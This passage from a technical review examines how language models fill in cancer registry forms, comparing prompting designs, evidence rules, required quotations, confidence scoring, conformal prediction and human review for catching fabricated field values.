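On this reading of the figures, the basic version filled in far too many values, since false values made up 92.35% of the counted entries and missed values only 0.30%. This contradicts Sommer and colleagues' description of that version as "overly conservative" and their statement that it missed most of the values.

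The two steps helped a great deal when the prompt had no examples. Once it had examples, they removed only a few more false values and raised the share of missed values from 19% to 27%. This would be expected if both steps make the same mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly answers "y" for 6% of the fields the note doesn't mention. The second prompt would lower the fabrication rate to 3% if it corrected half of those errors, but the same model is reading the same note, and a phrase that misled it once will often mislead it again.

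The measured benefit of examples may be overstated. Sommer and colleagues took both their internal test notes and their examples from the same ten training notes. Unless they kept each note out of its own prompt, the prompt could sometimes have contained the answer. The full system scored 0.604 on the internal test notes and 0.55 on the 200 hidden notes. This problem doesn't affect the gain from the two steps alone, from 0.330 to 0.423.

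The weak starting point also reflects the prompt more than it reflects MedGemma. In the other Turin study described earlier, the same model's best set-up filled in at most 3% of the fields that the reports did not mention.

### A short summary and fixed rules

Zabolotnii's system, LLM StructCore, never shows the model the form as a list of 134 blanks to fill. The model writes a summary of the note under nine headings, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and includes only facts that the note states. Ordinary code then does the rest:

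1. It splits the summary into pairs of names and values, such as "Heart Rate: 105 bpm".
2. It matches each name to an item on the form, allowing for abbreviations and synonyms.
3. It derives some items from others and deletes certain values that lack enough evidence.
4. It converts each value to the form's terms, so that 105 becomes "tachycardic", and enters "unknown" for everything else.

A model that has to write something for each of 134 items has 134 chances to invent a value. When writing a summary, it can leave out any item the report doesn't mention. The shorter output also suits small models. When Zabolotnii had a model with 4 billion parameters fill in all 134 items at once, more than 30% of its outputs were unreadable, but all ten of the summaries it wrote in a first test were readable.

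The evidence rules are specific to each item. To record active cancer, for example, the code needs a word for cancer and also a sign that the disease is active, such as "chemotherapy" or "progression". A mention of cancer screening or of a relative's cancer is not enough. These were the false positives on the 80 English development notes, with summaries by Mistral Large 3:

| Item | Without the rule | With the rule |
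|---|---|---|
| Active cancer | 18 | 4 |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 12 | 5 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 9 | 2 |
| Shortness of breath | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 14 |

Even so, the whole system returned 236 correct values and 170 false ones, and missed 128. Its fabrication rate was low, at most 1.6%, because the notes gave no value for more than 10,000 fields. But 42% of the values it recorded were false, so a research team would still have to check every entry.

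The rules can also add errors. The code enters "cardiovascular diseases" if the patient takes certain medicines, which is like inferring diabetes from metformin. That item had 13 false positives on the Italian notes, more than almost any other. An invented value from a fixed rule is at least easy to trace and correct, and the rule always gives the same result for the same summary.

Missed values were only 128 of the 298 errors, so the counts don't support Zabolotnii's attribution of more than 85% of the errors to facts missing from the summary. The choice of model affects the balance between correct and false values. On the ten training notes, Gemini Flash found 68 values and returned 35 false ones, while a small version of MedGemma found 57 and returned 13 false ones.

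LLM StructCore scored 0.63 on the hidden English notes, and the Munich system scored 0.55. The two systems used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the rules. Both teams also had few notes to experiment on. The EDEN collection (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) includes forms that clinical experts filled in for about six thousand notes, which would be enough to measure the effect of a single rule or example with much more confidence.

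### Required quotations

A program can also require a quotation for each value and record null if the quotation isn't in the report, as Vera Zúñiga's risk-score system does. The search is exact and takes little compute, and the quotation shows a human checker where to look.

Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, used the method on 24,588 summaries of published sarcoma cases, with 53 fields each. The program rejected about 3,800 answers because the quotation was not in the text. That is only about 0.3% of the 1.3 million fields, but nobody had to find those errors by hand.

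Reviewers then checked the output for 100 of the summaries. The system gave the right value in 1,059 cases and made 57 errors. In 34 of those errors, it returned a value where the reviewers found none, though each value came with a genuine quotation. The fabrication rate was about 0.8%. The reviewers did not look for values the system had missed, so there is no reliable omission rate.

A genuine quotation can still fail to support a value. According to Reichenpfader and colleagues, it may be background information, describe another tumour, or give the site of a metastasis instead of the original cancer. A length of time may be measured from the wrong starting point. The system was weakest on these fields, and only 69% of its answers for the location of the primary lesion were right. Tumour size in breast cancer carries a similar risk, because most of the pathology reports Jain and colleagues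 examined listed several sizes.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quotations models give support their claims. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and attach a quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but another model, acting as judge, found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, the share of fully supported claims was 78.3%.

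Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little. Nearly all of its claims had at least partial support, and the fully supported share rose to 85.1% when Zhang and colleagues searched the same guidelines for better quotations. A sentence of medical advice may contain three or four facts, while a form field contains one, so the problem should be smaller in a registry. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects single facts about plants and animals, the quotation supported the value in all 100 cases checked. The author was the only judge, though, and the true rate could be as low as about 96%.

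A stricter program could require the value to appear in the quotation. That would block "HER2: negative" with the quotation "HER2 pending", which an ordinary search would accept. But it would also block "normocardic" for a heart rate of 80, and corrected typing errors in the Portuguese reports. This check is better suited to fields where a number or word is copied than to fields where the text must be translated into codes.

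### The biopsy report in two steps

The report in the worked example reads: "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, ER positive, HER2 pending." A two-step prompt with required quotations should handle it like this:

| Field | Is there information in the report? | What value does the report give? | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Yes | 2, quoting "grade 2" | 2 |
| ER | Yes | Positive, quoting "ER positive" | Positive |
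| HER2 | Yes, but no result | Result pending, quoting "HER2 pending" | Code 7 |
| Tumour size | No | Not asked | Not stated |
| Lymph nodes examined | No | Not asked | Not stated |

HER2 is the difficult field because a report may mention the test while the result is still pending. If the model answers "yes" to the first question, the second prompt has to offer a code for a pending result, or the model may pick "negative". If it answers "no", the Munich program would record its single null answer, and the registry would not show that a result is pending. One solution is to allow three replies to the first question: the report gives a result, mentions the test without a result, or does not mention the test. The competition could not test this, because "unknown" is the only null answer on the Turin form.

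Now suppose the report also says "three cores, the longest 14 mm". The model might answer "yes" for tumour size and return 14 mm. Even the stricter program would accept this answer, because the quotation is genuine and contains the value. The prompt could prevent the error with a definition, such as "the largest dimension of the tumour, never the length of a core or specimen", and an example in which a core length leads to "not stated". But that example might also make the model reject real tumour sizes, so the hospital would need to test the new prompt on surgical reports that give a size as well as on biopsy reports that don't.

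## Can confidence scores and second checks send doubtful fields to a person?

Even with a careful prompt, a model can enter an invented value, such as the 14 mm length of a biopsy core as a tumour size. A person can catch the error by comparing the entry with the report, but checking every field takes almost as long as filling in the form by hand. Hospitals therefore need a way to pick out the doubtful entries. Telling the model to decline when unsure is not enough, since the models in Matheson and Castillo's cardiovascular registry study declined only 1% of items.

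In selective prediction, the usual alternative, a program gives each entry a confidence score, accepts entries that reach a threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer. This catches an invented value only if its score falls below the threshold, and an invented value can score as high as one taken from the report.

### What a threshold catches and what it costs

Coverage is the share of entries that the program accepts without review. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among accepted entries.

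Suppose a model fills in 10,000 fields, and the reports give a value for 2,000 of them. It makes 600 errors, including fabricated values for 400 (5%) of the 8,000 fields with no value in the reports. The table uses made-up but plausible numbers to show what happens at two thresholds.

| | All entries | Accepted at 0.80 | Accepted at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
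| Correct null answer | 7,600 | 7,100 | 5,800 |
| Wrong value | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Omission | 140 | 60 | 15 |
| Fabricated value | 400 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,980 | 7,100 |
| Error rate | 6.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Entries for the reviewer | | 1,020 | 2,900 |

At half a minute per entry, the reviewer works for about 8.5 hours at the lower threshold and 24 hours at the higher one. About one in three of the 1,020 entries reviewed at the lower threshold contains an error, compared with only one in ten of the 1,880 entries that the higher threshold adds.

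The 1.4% error rate understates the risk for accepted values because most of the accepted entries are null answers. Of the 1,285 values that pass the higher threshold, 80 (6%) are fabricated.

A registry that worries mainly about fabrication could apply the 0.95 threshold to values alone. The reviewer would then check 975 entries instead of 2,900, and the same 80 fabricated values would get through, but 125 omissions would go unreviewed. The registry could also ignore the scores and have someone check all 2,260 values the model returned. That is still fewer than 2,900 checks, and it would catch every fabricated value if the reviewer made no mistakes. On a sparse form, confidence scores have to be quite good to improve on this simple rule.

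A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the entries with a score of 0.9 are correct. Researchers measure this by sorting entries into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the band's accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of entries in each band.

Besides being well calibrated, the scores have to rank correct entries above wrong ones. The model in the example is right 94% of the time, so if it gave every entry a score of 0.94, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the correct entries from the wrong ones. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct entry has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

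### Where the scores come from

One possible score is the average probability the model gave to the word fragments in its answer. It reflects how predictable the wording is, so a model may write "HER2 negative" with high probability whether or not the report gives a result. A measurement copied from the wrong sentence can score just as high. *CeRTS* (2025) considers all the likely outputs, not only the one the model produced, which the fixed structure of JSON makes practical. But the probabilities aren't always available. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison because the company doesn't release their probabilities.

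A program can instead ask the model how confident it is, for example on a scale of 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* cites calibration errors of 0.06 to 0.13 for stated confidence on medical questions.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used a refinement called semantic entropy, which first groups answers that mean the same thing. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

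−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

If seven of ten answers amount to "HER2 negative" and three to "pending", the entropy is 0.61. If all ten amount to "negative", the entropy is 0, which indicates maximum confidence, even if the report contains no HER2 result. The method detects answers that vary, so it misses an invented value that the model repeats every time.

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) argues that semantic entropy doesn't fit form fields directly, because a field needs an exact value and not just the right meaning. When a field has a fixed list of codes, there are no differently worded answers to group by meaning, so the method only counts how often the codes match.

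Kumar tested three of these scores on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices, 27% of them incorrectly. The AUC was 0.71 for token probabilities, 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.74 for agreement across five samples. With a threshold of 0.5, each method accepted nearly every field, right or wrong. The test had only 267 fields, and invoices have problems that typed medical reports usually don't, such as blurred scans. Still, if the scores ranked a registry's fields this poorly, staff would have to review a large share of them to catch most of the errors.

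### Well calibrated overall, wrong on absent findings

The November 2026 study of oral cancer reports tested two decision models, Tev1 and Nimble. These models choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each, so they don't need a separate confidence estimate. Across all 25 fields, their calibration errors were only 0.026 and 0.022. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, 70% of Tev1's answers were accepted, and 97.7% of those were correct. At 0.95, 60% were accepted, and 98.9% of those were correct.

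Such averages can be misleading, as the bone invasion field shows. It had an option for specimens that contained no bone, which was the right answer for 532 of the 1,113 reports. Tev1 never chose that option and instead labelled those reports "not involved", which means that a pathologist examined the bone and found it free of cancer. Its average confidence on this field was 0.845, but it was right only half the time.

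*Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* attributes this to a consistent misreading of the options. The model put most of its probability on one answer, so its probabilities gave little warning of the error. A hospital can find such errors by measuring calibration for each field, with a separate measurement for reports that don't mention that field.

### Conformal prediction

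Conformal prediction calculates the threshold from examples instead of leaving someone to pick it. Suppose a hospital has several hundred reports with known HER2 entries and wants a method that is right at least 90% of the time:

1. For each example, take the probability that the model gave to the correct entry and subtract it from 1.
2. Find the result that 90% of the examples do not exceed. Say it is 0.85.
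3. For a new report, keep every possible entry whose result is no higher than 0.85, which means every entry with a probability of at least 15%.
4. If only one entry remains, accept it. Otherwise, send the field to a reviewer.

As long as the new reports resemble the examples, the remaining entries will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. If the model gives "negative" 75%, "pending" 20% and "positive" 5%, two entries remain and a person decides. But if the model gives "negative" 97% when the result is in fact pending, only "negative" remains and the program accepts it.

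The guarantee is an average over all reports, so the method can fail on reports that lack a value without breaking it. If 5% of reports don't give a value for a field, the method could fail on every one of them and still be right more than 90% of the time. A hospital could calibrate separately on missing values, but when it runs the method on new reports, it doesn't know which values are missing.

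Shrestha and Kim (2026) apply conformal prediction to extraction from medical texts in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, and *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* applies it to health records. Both start from the observation that models' own confidence scores are often badly calibrated.

Machcha and colleagues tested conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which is a different task from filling in a form. They removed essential facts from some questions, added an abstain option to others, and did both to a third group. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers that remained after step 3. This number generally rose when a question had an abstain option, but rose much less when essential facts were missing. Part of the difference may arise because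 a longer list of options leaves room for more answers to remain. Even so, a measure that rises so little when facts are missing is a poor way to detect fields whose values are not in the report.

Human annotators also judged whether abstaining was the right response to questions with missing facts. When a model abstained, they agreed 71% of the time. But it abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should.

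### Second readings by another model

If two models make different mistakes, a disagreement between them is a useful warning. The accuracy figures in the oral cancer study provide indirect evidence of this. In a sample of 200 reports, 30 had no recorded T category (the size and extent of the tumour). Nimble filled one in for 29 of the 30, even when it was given only two questions at a time. Tev1 made at most two errors across all 200 reports, so it must have left nearly all of the 30 blank. Comparing the two models would have flagged at least 27 of Nimble's 29 invented categories.

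The same model can also read a document twice, with different prompts. In Kumar's system, one prompt asks for each field in turn, which encourages the model to fill in fields that have no value. The other asks for whatever relevant values the model finds in the document, so it tends to miss inconspicuous ones. A value that only the field-by-field prompt returns is therefore suspect. Combining this comparison with token probabilities and measures of image quality raised the AUC to 0.93.

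A second model can also grade the first model's entries. The prompt in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) presents the entries as the work of an "untrustworthy AI assistant". The grader rates each one on a five-step scale from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect", and must consider whether a value is missing when it shouldn't be. This instruction matters because a grader that looks only for unsupported values would miss omissions.

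Bui, Rasool and colleagues (2026), in *Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data*, built a larger system for pathology reports. It has three stages:

1. Several language models independently extract each field and give a reason for the value.
2. Three other models check the values and reasons against the report.
3. A final step combines the results into one value, with an explanation that a person can check.

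They ran it on more than 6,100 reports from a public cancer collection and 510 from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Average accuracy on the public reports was 84.9%, as measured by the automated checks. Pathologists reviewed 138 reports and found accuracy of 99% for histology (tumour type), 96% for grade, 89% for stage and 88% for which side of the body the tumour was on. Accuracy was lowest for biomarkers, the group of fields that includes HER2, at 70.6%.

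In an interview (*AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity*, Allerton, 2026), Rasool says that combining models reduces the risk of hallucinations. This is plausible, but the published results don't include a fabrication rate, with or without the checking stages. The three checking models agreed closely with each other (correlations of 0.93 or more), which could mean that they were all right or that they made the same mistakes.

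Adding a second model helps only if it is clearly better than the first, or at least makes different mistakes. In a simulation on the oral cancer reports, sending Tev1's answers with confidence scores below 0.94 to a much stronger model, GLM-5.3-flash, raised accuracy from 91.7% to 98.2%. Sending doubtful answers to Qwen3.5 9B, which was about as accurate as Tev1, never raised accuracy above 92.7%. GLM-5.3-flash would have been slightly more accurate on its own (98.6%). The main reasons to combine the models are therefore cost and privacy, since only 38% of the answers would go to an outside service.

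### A combined score for heart scans

Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, describe CMR-EXTR, a system that extracts 52 values from reports of heart MRI scans. A model with 20 billion parameters produced the training data for a much smaller one, which a hospital can run offline. Each value's confidence is the average of three scores:

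- **Distribution.** How close is the value to the normal range for that measurement?
- **Stability.** How similar are the answers when the model reads the report three times?
- **Consistency.** Does the value fit with others in the report? For example, the heart's ejection fraction should equal its stroke volume divided by its volume when full.

Values with a confidence score below 0.7 go to a reviewer. In a check of 100 values on each side of that threshold, 42% of those below it were wrong, compared with 1% of those above it.

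These scores are much less suited to fields the report doesn't mention. Suppose the report doesn't give a measurement and the model invents an exactly average value in all three readings. Distribution and stability both score 1. If no formula involves the measurement, consistency gets a default score of 0.7. The average is 0.9, so the program accepts the invented value. If one of the three readings returns a null answer instead, stability drops to 0.67 and the average to 0.79, which still passes. The distribution score is highest for typical values, which are the ones a model is most likely to make up.

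CMR-EXTR's overall accuracy was 99.65%, or 40 errors in 11,440 entries. Half of the errors were values taken from another field. Some of these may be fabrications, but Yu and colleagues don't separately count errors on fields the report doesn't mention. The reference values apparently also came from the larger model, and people reviewed fewer than 1% of them. If so, CMR-EXTR could be marked correct for repeating a value the larger model made up.

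### What cancer registries have used

Cancer registries have worked with selective prediction for years, using older and smaller models than today's chatbots. *Why I'm not Answering* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2020), from Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories, presents a "deep abstaining classifier" for pathology reports from the SEER programme. For each field, the classifier chooses one of the registry's codes or an extra option to abstain. Training penalises both errors and abstentions, and lowering the penalty for abstaining makes the classifier decline more reports.

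On reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, the new classifier declined to code the cancer site in 24% of cases and coded the rest with 98.8% accuracy. An ordinary classifier that coded every report was 92.0% accurate. The ordinary classifier was just as accurate on the reports that the new one coded, so the improvement came entirely from selecting which reports to leave to a person.

In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a later version on 1.04 million reports. It had to reach the 97% accuracy that the National Cancer Institute requires.

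| Field | Accuracy if it codes every report | Accuracy on accepted reports | Reports declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as benign or invasive) | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| Site | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Side of the body | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| All five | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

For histology, the classifier met the target mainly by coding the common types. It declined to code 94% of the 9,258 reports on mixed ductal and lobular breast cancer, and got nearly all of the other 550 or so wrong. As with conformal prediction, a guarantee of average accuracy doesn't ensure accuracy on rare cases.

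These figures don't show how the classifier handles fields that the report doesn't mention. Registrars may have taken the correct code from another document, so a report that doesn't mention the histology can still have a histology code in the training data. An ordinary classifier trained on such data learns to guess the missing code. The abstaining classifier can decline to give one. Dhaubhadel and colleagues list insufficient information among the four main sources of its errors.

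Cancer registries now use this approach routinely. Slides from the National Cancer Institute describe a newer model, also with an abstain option, that runs in 19 registries and codes 23–27% of pathology reports automatically with more than 98% accuracy. An article by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, *New algorithm classifies US cancer reports 18× faster than traditional methods*, gives a lower share, 17.5% at a confidence threshold of 97%, for a version that reads all the reports on a case together. It puts the saving at 46,000 hours of staff time a year. Registrars fully review the reports below the threshold and also check some of those above it, because that is the only way to find errors the model made with high confidence.

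ORNL says its software helped cut the delay between diagnosis and the processing of pathology reports from 22 months to 14. These systems code a few fields that apply to nearly every cancer, such as site and histology. A long form is a harder test when the report doesn't mention most of its fields.

### The person who checks

The time saved depends on how the doubtful fields are spread across reports. In the oral cancer simulation, a reviewer who checked every Tev1 answer with confidence below 0.95 would look at 40% of the answers, and accuracy would reach 99.3%. But the reviewer would still have to open at least 89% of the reports, because each of those would contain at least one doubtful answer. Finding the right place in a report takes time even for a single field, so the time saved would probably be well below 60%.

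The simulation also assumed that the reviewer is always right. At the Kentucky Cancer Registry, one specialist quickly sorts incoming pathology reports into those the registry needs and those it doesn't. For *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two other specialists read 600 reports in full, with a third settling disagreements. Half of the reports had first been labelled as needed, but the full reading found that only 39.8% were. The first labels deliberately leaned towards keeping reports to avoid missing a cancer, but the gap still shows how far a quick check can differ from a careful one.

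People who check a computer's suggestions tend to accept plausible ones, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer could easily accept an invented "HER2 negative" this way. The bias probably gets stronger when most suggestions are right. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial protocols, two experts reviewed the model's 40 lowest-confidence values and confirmed 35. They also confirmed all 24 values in a random sample. The model may have been that accurate, but if the experts saw its answers before forming their own, some of the agreement could be due to automation bias.

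Heidi Hanson, who helps lead the registry project at Oak Ridge, considers the computer's suggestion helpful even when a report falls below the confidence threshold. The suggestion may well save time, but it also gives the registrar a ready-made answer in the cases where the model is least reliable. For fields where the model often invents values, it might be safer to have the registrar enter a value before seeing the model's answer.

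Showing the reviewer the source passage should help, because they can then compare the entry with the report instead of judging whether it sounds right. "HER2: negative" is obviously wrong next to "HER2 pending". The passage has to be long enough to show what the value refers to. If the screen shows only "the longest 14 mm", a tumour size of 14 mm looks correct, but the full phrase, "three cores, the longest 14 mm", shows that 14 mm is the length of a core. A quotation is also better evidence than the model's own explanation, which can make an invented value sound convincing.

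None of these studies measured how many invented values reviewers catch, with or without the source passage. A hospital could find out by adding values it knows are invented to the review queue and counting how many its staff reject. It would have to test null answers separately, because a correct null has no source passage and the reviewer can confirm it only by reading the whole report.
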